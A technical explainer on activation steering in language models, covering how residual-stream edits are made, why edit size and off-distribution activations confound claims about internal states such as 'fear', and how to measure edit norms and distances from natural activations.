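# Activation steering and residual-stream interventions: controlling for norm and distribution shift before attributing behaviour to an internal state

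## Residual-stream edits and what is inferred from them

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing its activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, while leaving the weights and prompt unchanged. The experimenter changes a vector partway through the computation, and the remaining layers compute from the changed value. Some people use the technique for control, for instance to make a model's writing less toxic. Others use it as evidence about what happens inside the model. If adding a vector labelled "fear" makes a model turn down more bets, they might conclude that an internal state of fear made the model cautious. "Internal state" here means a value carried in the activations that the unedited model also produces and that later computation uses; the term implies nothing about experience. Whether an experiment supports such a conclusion depends on how large the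 edit was, whether it moved the activations outside their usual range, and what else it changed.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as a communication channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the original token embedding and everything earlier layers have added. Anything a layer or an experimenter adds therefore stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. An activation here means the value of the stream at one layer and one token position. It is a list of 1,600 numbers in the older model GPT-2-XL and of several thousand in many newer models.

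Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP, which processes each position by itself. *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers* (2026) gives the two updates, which in simplified notation are:

h ← h + Attn(Norm(h)), then h ← h + MLP(Norm(h))

The Norm step rescales the activation before the layer reads it. A common version, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight γ:

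RMSNorm(h) = γ ⊙ h / rms(h), where rms(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²)/d)

Multiplying h by any positive constant leaves its normalised value unchanged, as *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out, so a layer receives an activation's direction but not its length. The same steering vector can therefore change a short activation's direction a lot but barely affect a long one's. Normalisation acts only on the copy of the stream that each block reads, so the norm (length) of the stream itself grows with depth, according to *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026). As a result, the same edit may change the direction much less at a late layer than at an early one.

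After the last layer, the model normalises the residual stream once more and multiplies it by an "unembedding" matrix, which gives every token in the vocabulary a real number called its logit. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total, so the difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of a steering vector by computing the answer-token logits for each prompt with and without the vector. When the model must choose between two answers, a convenient score is the logit difference, which is one answer's logit minus the other's.

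### Four ways to edit an activation

Write h for the original activation and h′ for the edited one. The simplest edit adds a fixed vector v with some strength α:

h′ = h + αv

*Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart et al., 2023) built such vectors from a single pair of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "Hate" from those for "Love". With a "weddings" vector added at the best layer, GPT-2-XL used wedding-related words in more than 90% of its completions, compared with about 2% without it. Papers define the strength α differently, so a reported coefficient of 10 cannot be interpreted without knowing which definition the paper uses. Turner and colleagues multiply the raw difference by α. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) first scales v to length one, so α is the length of the edit. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*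 (Lu, Chaudhury et al., 2026) also multiplies by the length of the current activation, so α is the edit's length as a proportion of the activation's.

Removing a direction, usually called ablation, subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it. With v̂ for v scaled to length one:

h′ = h − (h·v̂)v̂

Experimenters may add a vector at one layer but remove a direction at every layer, as *AbsTopK* (2025) does, because a later layer could otherwise write the direction back. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026) removed an axis running from negative to positive emotion at every layer and token position in three language models. This made the models worse at classifying sentiment, whereas removing random directions did not. Ablation tests whether a model needs a direction for some behaviour, while addition tests whether the direction is enough to produce it, and a direction can pass either test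 and fail the other.

Clamping works on a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few directions drawn from a large learned dictionary. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the encoder and the decoder, here with h for the activation:

z = σ(hW_enc + b_enc), ĥ = zW_dec + b_dec

The encoder's output z holds one activation value per feature, and there are far more features than coordinates in h. The function σ sets most of these values to zero; in the widely used Gemma Scope SAEs, it zeroes every value below a learned threshold. Row f of the decoder matrix is the direction d_f that feature f contributes. Training penalises both inaccurate reconstruction and the number of active features. People or other models later give features names such as "fear" or "baseball" based on the texts that activate them, so each label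 is a hypothesis. Researchers also run the encoder on edited activations to see which features have changed, but the results can be misleading when the SAE was trained on natural activations.

To clamp feature f to a value c, Jørgensen and Hansen overwrite z_f with c, decode, and add back the reconstruction error h − ĥ. The decoder is linear, so everything except feature f cancels:

h′ = h + (c − z_f)d_f

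Clamping is therefore vector addition with a strength that depends on the input. A feature already at c gets no push at all.

Patching replaces the activation on input x with the one recorded on another input x̃:

h′(x) = h(x̃)

A partial patch replaces only the component of h(x) in a chosen set of directions. One advantage of a full patch over the other edits is that the model itself computed the inserted value, though for a different prompt.

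### Building a vector from prompt pairs

Many steering vectors are differences of means. The experimenter collects activations at one layer on prompts that show some property and on prompts that do not, averages each group, and subtracts:

v = mean(h on prompts with the property) − mean(h on prompts without it)

When the prompts come in matched pairs, this equals the average of the differences within pairs, as Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces*, note. An invented example shows the arithmetic. Suppose that activations had two coordinates, the first tracking fear and the second tracking urgency, and that an experimenter wrote three pairs of sentences:

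| Fearful sentence | Activation | Neutral sentence | Activation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is forcing the back door. | (7, 4) | Someone is painting the back door. | (2, 1) | (5, 3) |
| The rope is starting to fray. | (6, 3) | The rope is starting to dry. | (2, 2) | (4, 1) |
| The doctor must see me tonight. | (5, 5) | The doctor can see me in spring. | (2, 3) | (3, 2) |
| Mean | (6, 4) | Mean | (2, 2) | (4, 2) |

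Doors, ropes and doctors cancel out because they appear in both sets of sentences, but urgency remains because the frightening sentences are also the urgent ones. The vector (4, 2) is labelled "fear" but partly represents urgency. In a real model, nobody knows beforehand what the coordinates track, so the table's last column would not reveal that the vector mixes the two.

The choice of contrast matters as much as the choice of examples. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues point out that "This film is wonderful" can be contrasted with "This film is awful" or with "This film lasts two hours". The first pair contrasts praise with blame and the second contrasts it with no opinion, so they give different vectors, though one might call both positive sentiment. The token positions matter too. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*,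 looked for a vector for backtracking, in which some models stop mid-argument to try another approach. Their best vectors came from activations roughly 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began.

Suppose the invented experimenter builds a "fear" vector in this way from a larger set of pairs, scales it to a norm of 16, and adds it at a layer where activations have a median norm of 80. The model chooses between sure sums and gambles, and it declines 30% of the gambles without the vector and 55% with it.

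Tak and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on Qwen3-4B, using vectors from a probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) instead of a difference of means. The model chose between a guaranteed amount and a lottery, with varying stakes. Unedited, it switched to the lottery almost exactly when the lottery's expected value exceeded the guaranteed amount. A fear vector made the model more cautious, though it still gambled more as the payoff improved. When the prompt instead told the model to act afraid, it nearly stopped gambling.

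### What else could have changed the behaviour

Researchers usually infer from results like these that state X caused the change, because they added a vector labelled X and the behaviour changed as X would lead one to expect. But the label describes only how the experimenter chose the prompts. At least four other explanations fit the hypothetical rise from 30% to 55%, and more than one can be true at once.

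The edit may have worked because it was large. If adding a vector of norm 16 in almost any direction makes this model more hesitant, the effect isn't due to fear. Ward and colleagues found a mild form of this problem when they added random noise to their reasoning model. The share of "Wait" among its output words rose, and the text apparently remained coherent. The backtracking vector had a much larger effect than the noise, so size doesn't explain their result, but comparing only with the unedited model would have overstated it.

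A second possibility is that the edited activation was off-distribution, meaning unlike anything that ordinary inputs produce at that site. Later layers learned to handle natural activations, so their response to others may reveal little about how the model normally works. Even a small edit can be off-distribution if it moves the activation in a direction that never varies on real text, whereas a large change made by patching between two very different prompts can still end at a natural value. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, studied vectors that make a model carry out a task, such as translating English into Spanish. The vectors that worked were 77 times (in a Qwen model) and 26 times (in a Llama model) as long as the typical change in activation between a prompt that demonstrated the task and a scrambled version of it.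 When scaled down to that length, they had almost no effect. Shih and colleagues measured only the displacement and did not estimate how improbable the resulting activations were, but an edit tens of times larger than the natural change is hard to describe as restoring a normal condition.

The vector may also favour certain output words directly. Because the stream is additive, an added vector reaches the unembedding even if every layer in between ignores it. Let u_a and u_b be the unembedding directions for two answer tokens, with the final γ folded in. Holding the final normalisation fixed, the vector's direct contribution to their logit difference is

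α v·(u_a − u_b) / rms(h_final)

If the invented vector points towards "No" and away from "Yes", the model will decline more bets, but it will also be more likely to deny that Paris is in France. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) gives reason to take this explanation seriously. Across five models, a measure of how strongly the model's unembedding favours the target token predicted which concepts were steerable, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91. The explanation does not cover every case. The backtracking vector that Ward and colleagues took from layer 10 of the base model produced backtracking even though it had no significant positive projection onto "wait" or "but". Vectors from later layers did project onto those words but steered less well. However, these projections measure only a vector's direct effect on the output, and a later layer could still respond to the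 vector by promoting "wait".

Finally, the vector may carry a second concept, like the urgency in the table. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) raises this objection to emotion vectors in general. People describe situations in emotional language, so a model's representation of a situation (few options left, someone watching, no way to undo the action) will correlate with emotion words in its training text. A vector extracted from stories about desperation will pick up the situation along with the emotion, and steering with it may work through the situation alone. The extraction method therefore cannot separate the two accounts, though the situational one may still be wrong. Peiris proposes to decide between them by applying emotion vectors and SAE features to the same episodes. The objection is a problem for the invented experiment, because a model that represents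 danger without anything one would call fear might still sensibly turn down bets.

### Three claims of rising strength

Shih and colleagues distinguish three properties that steering studies often conflate. The weakest is that the edit changes behaviour. Comparing runs with and without the vector is enough to establish this, and it holds whichever of the rival explanations is correct. It may be all that someone who only wants to control a model needs.

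A stronger claim is that the effect is specific to this direction, so that other vectors of the same size do not produce it. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) added a fear direction to a model that judges photographs of earthquake-damaged buildings, and the share of unsafe buildings it flagged rose from 27.0% to 75.7% (from 10 to 28 of the 37 in the test set). Random directions of matched norm and a happiness direction had no significant effect. Specificity varies between cases, though. In the Qwen setting that Shih and colleagues tested, a vector for a different task worked about as well as the intended one. Even where specificity holds, it rules out only some alternative explanations, because a vector that favours the word "unsafe", or that carries danger along with fear, would also have a specific effect.

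The strongest claim is that the edit sets a state that the model itself uses. For this to be true, the unedited model must produce the same value, and later layers must treat the edited value as they would the natural one. Shih and colleagues could test this in a puzzle with a known rule by checking whether the model applied its next move to the altered state. Fear has no such rule, so the claim about the invented vector would at least need evidence that frightening prompts move activations in the same direction by a comparable amount, that this movement makes the model decline gambles without any edit, and that removing the direction reduces those refusals.

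## Measuring and matching the size of an edit

The invented fear vector has a norm of 16. Whether that is a large edit depends on the activations it is added to. The coefficient α alone does not determine an edit's norm. As Raj (2026) points out in *How Far Can You Steer?*, difference-of-means vectors are longer for some behaviours and layers than for others. A coefficient of 2 on one vector can therefore be a smaller edit than a coefficient of 1 on another.

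### Activation norms across layers, models and tokens

*Transforming Rank* (2026) derives the rate at which the residual stream lengthens with depth in a simplified network, where the squared norm grows in a straight line:

‖h_ℓ‖² = ‖h_0‖²(1 + kℓ)

Here ℓ counts layers and k depends on how much each layer writes. If each layer's output is roughly at right angles to what the stream already holds, the squared lengths add by Pythagoras's theorem, so the norm grows with the square root of depth.

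Real models can depart from this rule in either direction. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) describes layers whose outputs correlate with what is already in the stream, which makes its norm grow faster. The model in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) divides the stream by the square root of the number of sublayers that have written to it, which should keep the norm roughly constant. The norm can also grow abruptly. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) reports norms of about 75 at one layer of a two-billion-parameter model and about 188 two layers later. An edit of norm 16 would be 21% of the activation's norm at the first layer and 9% at the second.

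Norms also vary between tokens at the same layer. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, measured this in seven models, three quarters of the way through each network. At the last token of the prompt, the standard deviation of the norm was 6% to 9% of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models but 53% in Gemma-2-9B. Across all prompt tokens it was between 100% and 479%, partly because the first token can have a disproportionately large norm. An average that includes the first token would make an edit look far smaller than it is at the tokens where the model forms its answer. The median norm over the edited positions is safer.

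### Relative size and the natural-change ratio

The relative size of an edit is its norm divided by the typical norm of activations at that layer:

relative size = ‖h′ − h‖ / median ‖h‖

For the invented vector, the ratio of the edit's length to the token's norm is 16/80, or 0.2. With a fixed vector, this ratio varies from token to token. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026) keep it constant in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, as Lu and colleagues do, by making the edit's length a set fraction of each token's norm.

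Relative size limits how far the edit can turn the activation, and so how different the next layer's input can be. It gives no indication of whether ordinary prompts ever produce a change that big. If all activations at a layer share a large constant component, every norm will be large while the differences between prompts stay small, and an edit of relative size 0.2 could exceed any difference between two real inputs. So the experimenter also needs a second ratio:

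natural-change ratio = ‖h′ − h‖ / median ‖h(x₁) − h(x₂)‖

where x₁ and x₂ are real prompts that differ in the property of interest. By a ratio of this kind, the task vectors that Shih and colleagues studied came out tens of times too long.

The choice of denominator can make a large edit look harmless. To extend the invented example, suppose a frightening sentence and its neutral partner typically lie 20 apart at this layer, and the raw difference of means had a norm of 4 before the experimenter scaled it up to 16. The formula above gives a ratio of 16/20, or 0.8. But most of that distance of 20 comes from peculiarities of each pair, which averaging cancels. Along the fear direction, frightening sentences differ from neutral ones by only 4 on average, since the pairwise differences average to the raw vector. The edit therefore goes 16/4, or four times, as far along this direction as frightening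 text does. Both ratios are worth reporting. For a difference-of-means vector that nobody has rescaled, the second ratio is α.

Neither ratio takes account of how much activations normally vary in each direction, which requires distance measures that use their covariance.

### What normalisation does to a large edit

Suppose the steering vector lies at right angles to the activation, as two random vectors in several thousand dimensions very nearly do. Write ρ for the relative size. The edit multiplies the activation's norm by √(1 + ρ²) and turns the activation by arctan ρ. The next layer then normalises the result, which shrinks the original content to 1/√(1 + ρ²) of the scale it would otherwise have had. For activations of norm 80:

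| Norm of edit | Relative size | New norm | Turn | Scale of original content after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.05 | 80.1 | 2.9° | 99.9% |
| 16 | 0.2 | 81.6 | 11.3° | 98% |
| 40 | 0.5 | 89.4 | 26.6° | 89% |
| 80 | 1 | 113.1 | 45.0° | 71% |
| 160 | 2 | 178.9 | 63.4° | 45% |

With the edit of 16, the next layer receives the model's information about the gamble at nearly full strength, plus a small addition. The edit of 160 reduces that information to less than half its usual strength. If the model then declines more bets, the weakened information may be the reason. An edit that points partly in the same direction as the activation increases the activation's norm more, and changes its direction less, than the table shows.

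A large edit also weakens what later layers contribute, because normalisation keeps their outputs from growing to match the longer activation. Suppose a later layer writes a vector of norm 20 at right angles to the stream. That would turn an activation of norm 80 by 14 degrees, but it would turn one of norm 178.9 by only 6. As α increases further, the steering vector swamps everything else in the stream, and the logit difference between two answer tokens approaches a constant:

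√d · v̂·(u_a − u_b)

where d is the number of coordinates and u_a and u_b are again the tokens' unembedding directions. The prompt no longer appears in the expression, so the model would give the same answer to every question. Before that point it will usually have stopped writing sensible text, but a test that reads only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" would not reveal this.

### Sizes for ablation, clamping and patching

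Ablation has no coefficient to report. It removes the component h·v̂, so the norm of the edit is |h·v̂| and differs from prompt to prompt. If an activation of norm 80 has a component of 16 along the direction, ablation leaves a norm of 78.4 and turns the activation by 11.5 degrees. The experimenter should report the median and range of |h·v̂|/‖h‖, at each layer if the ablation applies at every layer. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the component along a random direction is typically about 1/64 of the norm, or 1.25 for an activation of norm 80, so ablating a random direction is a much smaller edit than ablating one the model uses heavily.

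Ablation can also give a component a value it never has on real prompts. If h·v̂ lies between 25 and 35 on every real prompt, setting it to zero changes it by about 30, although no two prompts differ by more than 10. The experimenter should therefore report both the amount removed and the range of h·v̂ on real prompts.

Clamping an SAE feature to a value c is an edit of norm |c − z_f|·‖d_f‖, where z_f is the feature's current value and d_f is its decoder direction. If d_f has length one and c is 50, the edit has norm 50 at a token where the feature is inactive, but norm 20 at a token where its value is already 30. For an activation of norm 80, the larger edit is about 0.63 of the activation's norm. An average over both kinds of token would not represent the edit size at either, so it is better to report them separately. It is also better to compare c with the highest values the feature reaches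 on ordinary text.

A full patch is a natural change by definition, but its size still matters, because a patch between two unrelated prompts changes far more than the property under study.

### How far a model can be steered

Raj's study, from November 2026, offers the fullest measurements of what edits of different sizes cost. Raj used four chat models with seven or eight billion parameters and seven behaviours, among them sycophancy, refusal and a preference for self-preservation. For each behaviour and layer, the steering vector was the mean difference between activations on two opposite answers to the same questions. Raj then rescaled the seven vectors at each layer to their average norm m:

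ṽ = (m/‖v‖)v

An edit with coefficient α has norm |α|m, so with r for the mean norm of unedited activations at that layer, its relative size is

η = |α|m/r

The coefficients ran from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. Since m is the average length of a raw difference of means, the strongest edits were about twice as long as the average contrast between opposite answers. For behaviours with shorter raw vectors, the strongest edits were larger still relative to the behaviour's own contrast.

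Raj first chose the layer by behavioural effect alone. Raj then chose the coefficient with the largest effect among those that kept losses on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning within a budget of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The budget applied to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is stricter than applying it to the measured loss. Raj tested the chosen layer and coefficient, unchanged, on new questions. Four models, seven behaviours and two directions (more or less of the behaviour) gave 56 cases for each budget.

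Under the 1-point budget, the best coefficient was zero in 32 of the 56 cases, meaning that no edit in the range was both useful and within the budget. Of the other 24, only 9 kept both their behavioural effect and their capability on the new questions. At 3 points, 40 of 55 nonzero edits did so, and at 5 points, 43 of 56. The edits that failed usually did so on capability. The behavioural effects were steady, with the probability of the targeted answer moving by an average of 0.125 in the selection data and 0.124 in the new data. Raj acknowledges that some of the failures at 1 point may be statistical, because a confidence interval from a finite test can extend more than a point below zero even when the edit does no harm.

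The models had different limits. At 1 point, Mistral kept four of its five nonzero edits and Llama 2 kept none of its three. At 3 points, however, Mistral did worst (8 of 14) and Qwen2.5 did best (12 of 14). The fact that one model tolerates a given strength is therefore weak evidence that another will, even for the same behaviour.

Edits chosen under the 3-point budget still harmed abilities outside the three benchmarks. They raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, by 6.6% on average. The increase tended to be larger for edits with a greater relative size, η (rank correlation 0.82). Accuracy on school-level maths problems fell by 10 points on average, though the test had only 64 problems and the fall was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. An experimenter who measures gambling choices while steering for fear has reason to check arithmetic separately,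 since a model that can no longer compute an expected value may well turn down more bets.

Edits of equal relative size can have different effects at different layers. In another experiment, Raj fixed η at 0.2, as in the invented example, and measured how much steering one behaviour changed another. The average change was about 0.036 at 42% depth and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths tested. The difference was sharper in *Look Before You Steer*, where steering that worked at the layer with norm 75 made the text incoherent at the layer with norm 188. The paper attributes this to the same coefficients pushing 2.5 times harder at the later layer. But if the push grew in proportion to the activations, its relative size was the same at both layers, and something else must have made the later layer more fragile, perhaps how few layers remained after it.

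### Turning an activation without lengthening it

Adding a vector to an activation changes both its direction and its norm. Some researchers prefer spherical steering, which rotates the activation towards the concept while keeping its norm fixed. They argue that direction encodes concepts and that changing the norm only disturbs the model. In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva tested both claims on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using datasets for truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment.

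They first trained linear probes to detect each concept from the raw activation, from the activation scaled to length one, and from the norm alone. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes for sentiment in film reviews reached 92.5% accuracy with the raw activation, 92.4% with the scaled activation, and 53.4% with the norm alone. Across all models and datasets, removing the norm changed accuracy by less than one percentage point, while the norm alone gave between 45% and 58%, close to guessing. The activation's direction evidently contains the information a linear probe needs to detect these concepts, though a probe's success does not establish that the model uses the same information.

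The second part of the argument did less well. Call the cosine between an activation and the concept direction its concept score. Spherical steering sets the score to a target q at every token:

h′ = ‖h‖(q v̂ + √(1 − q²) ŵ)

where ŵ is the direction of everything in the activation at right angles to v̂. The experimenter can reach the same score by addition, choosing α separately for each token and letting the norm change. For an activation that starts at right angles to v̂, this takes an edit of relative size q/√(1 − q²). The two methods then produce activations that point the same way and differ only in length. At high scores the spherical method did far more damage, both to perplexity and to accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

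Aparin and Gaintseva also multiplied the spherically steered activation by factors between 0.9 and 1.2 to isolate the effect of the norm. The table gives the averages for the original norm and for a norm 20% larger. The second column is the equivalent relative size from the formula above. Perplexity is a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the task columns give the gain in percentage points on the concept being steered.

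| Concept score | Equivalent relative size | Perplexity, original norm | Perplexity, norm × 1.2 | Task gain, original norm | Task gain, norm × 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 1.12 | 1.59 | 0.84 |
| 0.3 | 0.31 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 6.03 | 6.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 7.98 | 6.21 | 6.72 | 7.33 |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 151.8 | 83.5 | 3.45 | 4.83 |

At the highest score, the longer norm cut perplexity from 152 times its normal level to 84 times and barely affected the task. This probably matters little in practice, since the model is no more usable at 84 times than at 152. At a score of 0.3, where the model still works fairly well, the norm made almost no difference. More importantly, most of the gain came by 0.3, and raising the score to 0.5 added less than 1.5 points while perplexity rose several-fold.

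It is unclear why the norm matters, because normalisation removes it before the next layer reads the stream. That layer therefore writes the same output whatever the norm, and the norm changes only how much that output counts when it is added to the stream. Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that an activation with a larger norm has more capacity to represent the rest of the context alongside the concept, but normalisation gives the next layer the same input either way. A simpler explanation would be that later layers respond badly to a strongly rotated activation, and that a larger norm dilutes their response.

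Restoring the norm after an ordinary addition with fixed α made little difference to the results. A method that rotated every token's activation by the same angle also preserved the norm, but it raised perplexity much more at high strengths. How an edit is spread across tokens therefore also matters, and preserving the norm is not enough to show that an edit was gentle.

### One direction with four effects

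A larger edit can have a different effect, although in the cases so far it has only strengthened the same one, at least until the model breaks down. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) used gradient descent to train a single steering vector together with four coefficients. At each of the four resulting norms, the vector steers the model towards a different task, such as writing with negative sentiment, without steering it towards the other three. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer towards their own task, but whose sum steers towards a third, unrelated task.

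These experiments test the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that concepts correspond to directions in activation space. In one version, a longer component along a direction means a more intense or more certain concept, and adding two directions combines their concepts. The first experiment contradicts the claim about intensity, and the second contradicts the claim about combination. Norm could select a task because different norms turn the activation by different angles, and a later neuron may respond only within a certain range of angles. For example, a neuron might fire after a turn of 10 degrees but not after 30, where a different neuron fires instead.

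Hewitt optimised these vectors to behave this way, so they may be unlike the differences of means and SAE directions that researchers normally use. Hewitt sees no reason to call the usual vectors more natural. He argues that an average of many activations is itself an odd object in a space with thousands of dimensions, and that vectors trained by gradient descent steer better while doing less damage to the text. He says anyone who relies on the distinction should define naturalness precisely and show that the definition excludes his counterexamples.

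The reply is strong when steering is used for control, because all that matters then is whether the vector works. It is weaker when steering is used as evidence about an internal state, because the unedited model must then produce a similar value on real prompts, which can be measured. The natural-change ratio is only a start on the definition Hewitt asks for, because one of his four norms might be no larger than an ordinary difference between prompts. His experiments also don't show how often a difference-of-means vector has different effects at different sizes, and he accepts that some directions may be truly linear. Even so, the experiments undermine the common inference that a smaller vector has the same effect, only weaker. If the invented fear vector makes the model cautious at norm 16, it may not make the model slightly cautious at norm 4, the size at which frightening text would produce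 it.

### Choosing and reporting a range of sizes

Reporting results for a single tuned coefficient hides how the effect changes with the size of the edit, and tuning favours whichever value gave the most striking result. Xenos and colleagues compared steering methods by each method's best score among strengths that kept fluency and relevance to the prompt above 85%. That is a sensible way to rank methods, and they also published results at other thresholds, but a claim about an internal state needs evidence of how the effect changes with size.

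The experimenter can start by recording unedited activations at the layer and token positions to be edited, and computing their median norm. Next, comparing activations on pairs of real prompts that differ in the property shows how large the natural change is, both in total length and along the steering direction. The smallest edit should be no larger than the natural change along that direction, and each later edit might be twice the size of the last, until unrelated abilities clearly suffer. For the invented vector, this would mean norms of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64, or 0.05 to 0.8 times the median norm.

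The range of coefficients should include negative values. When Raj had the models write free text, a judge scored their hallucinations at 1.86 on a four-point scale without steering, and at about 2.08 with either a positive or a negative coefficient on the hallucination vector. A vector that controlled hallucination should have reduced it in one direction. The increase in both directions suggests that disruption accounted for at least part of the effect, which positive coefficients alone would not have shown.

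At every edit size, the experimenter should measure the target behaviour, some unrelated abilities and the effect of comparison vectors of equal norm. If one size will be the headline result, the experimenter should choose it using one set of prompts and test it on another, as Raj did. The report should give the results for every size, along with the vector's norm, the median activation norm and the natural change at each layer, so that readers can convert the coefficients themselves.

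How to interpret the invented result depends on the rest of its curve. Suppose the share of declined gambles rises from 30% to 37% at norm 4, the size of the change that frightening text produces, and falls below 30% when the experimenter subtracts the vector. The 55% at norm 16 then looks like an exaggerated form of the model's response to a change of ordinary size. Suppose instead that the share stays at 30% up to norm 8 and then jumps. The vector would still make the model cautious at large norms, but the experiment would give no evidence that the amount of fear in ordinary text influences its bets.

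## Measuring how far an edited activation is from natural ones

Two edits of equal norm can differ greatly in how far they take an activation from those that ordinary prompts produce. Suppose that activations at some layer have a standard deviation of 10 along one axis and 1 along another. A step of 10 along the first axis is one standard deviation, which is a common difference between ordinary prompts. A step of 10 along the second is ten standard deviations, which probably no prompt produces, so that edit is clearly off-distribution even though it is the same size.

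### Four distance measures

Mahalanobis distance measures each direction in its own standard deviations. With μ for the mean of natural activations and Σ for their covariance matrix, the distance of an edited activation from the mean is

D(h′) = √((h′ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h′ − μ))

The formula becomes √(δᵀΣ⁻¹δ) when applied to the edit itself, δ = h′ − h. This length is 1 for the step along the high-variance axis and 10 for the step along the low-variance axis. The experimenter should report it as well as D(h′), because D(h′) can barely change even when the edit is very unusual. In 4,096 dimensions, natural activations lie about 64 from their mean, since each dimension adds about 1 to the squared distance. An edit of length 10 typically raises that distance to only 64.8.

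The estimated covariance matrix for 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million distinct entries and can be inverted only if the experimenter collects more than 4,096 activations. A good estimate takes many more, because inversion gives the most weight to the smallest variances, which are the hardest to estimate. A simpler check uses only the steering direction and divides the edit's norm by the standard deviation of h·v̂ on natural prompts. A few hundred prompts should be enough, and the result is never larger than the edit's full Mahalanobis length. If activations on the invented gambling prompts had a standard deviation of 4 along the fear direction, the vector of norm 16 would be at least four standard deviations long.

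Mahalanobis distance works best when natural activations form a single ellipsoidal cloud. Nearest-neighbour distance makes no such assumption. It compares the edited activation with a stored bank of natural ones, x₁ to x_n:

D_NN(h′) = min_i ‖h′ − x_i‖

The bank has to be large, and even then a new natural activation will lie some distance from its nearest neighbour in the bank. The baseline should therefore be this distance, measured for natural activations outside the bank. A large baseline can hide the effect of an edit. If natural activations typically lie 20 from their nearest neighbour, a step of 10 in a direction along which they never vary raises the distance only to about 22.

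A third measure fits a flat surface to the natural activations around each stored one. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, take the nearest neighbours of x_i and keep enough principal components (the directions in which those neighbours vary most) to explain at least 95% of their variance. With P_i for projection onto those components, the residual is

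D_PCA(h′) = min_i ‖(I − P_i)(h′ − x_i)‖

This detects movement away from the surface but not movement along it, however large. Each neighbourhood also needs to contain many points, because k neighbours can reveal at most k − 1 directions of variation.

Earth mover's distance compares two populations instead of scoring one activation. It is the least average distance over which one would have to move the natural activations to turn them into the edited ones:

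EMD = min_γ Σ_ij γ_ij ‖x_i − h′_j‖

where γ_ij is the share of the population that moves from x_i to h′_j. The choice of populations matters a lot. Adding the same vector to every activation shifts the whole population by that vector, so comparing activations before and after the invented edit gives exactly 16, whatever the direction. It is more informative to compare the edited neutral prompts with natural frightening ones. Their means lie 12 apart, because the edit goes 16 along a direction in which frightening text goes 4, so the earth mover's distance is at least 12. Finite samples also differ by chance, so this number needs a baseline from two natural samples of the same size.

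To illustrate the differences, suppose natural activations lie evenly around a circle of radius 10 centred on the origin, and the bank covers the circle densely.

| Measure | A natural activation | The empty centre, (0, 0) | Far outside, (10, 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 1.4 | 0 | 3.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | about 0 | 10 | 12.4 |
| Local principal-component residual | about 0 | 10 | 0 |

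By Mahalanobis distance, the empty centre is more typical than any real activation. The residual is zero at (10, 20) because that point lies on the tangent to the circle at (10, 0). Earth mover's distance would not detect an edit that moved every activation to the opposite side of the circle, because the population would look the same even though each activation would now belong to the wrong prompt. The other measures would miss this too, since they test only whether some prompt produces such an activation, not whether it fits the rest of the current prompt. The experimenter can catch it by comparing each edited activation with natural ones from closely matched prompts instead of from web text in general.

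### Steered activations that no prompt produces

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove that a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt produces. The function from prompts to activations is not surjective, meaning that it does not reach every point in activation space. This result can make measuring an edited activation's distance from natural ones look unnecessary.

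A vocabulary is finite, so the set of possible prompts is countable. The activations they produce at a given site are therefore a countable set of points in a continuous space, and a shift by a randomly drawn vector has probability zero of landing on one of them.

Real steering vectors are not random, since researchers compute them from the model's own activations. To cover differences of means, Mishra and colleagues take any two prompts s and s′ and treat the mismatch between them as a function of the model's weights Θ:

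g(Θ) = ‖h(s′) − (h(s) + v)‖²

If the model uses smooth activation functions such as GELU, g equals its own Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that random initialisation has probability zero of hitting. One setting of the weights where g is above zero therefore rules out the first case, and the proof constructs one for vectors built from at least two prompts on each side. An earlier proof by Nikolaou and colleagues, that different prompts almost surely give different activations, extends the argument from random initial weights to trained ones. A further theorem shows that even if a vector is designed to hit another prompt's activation exactly, the activations at the next token almost surely differ.

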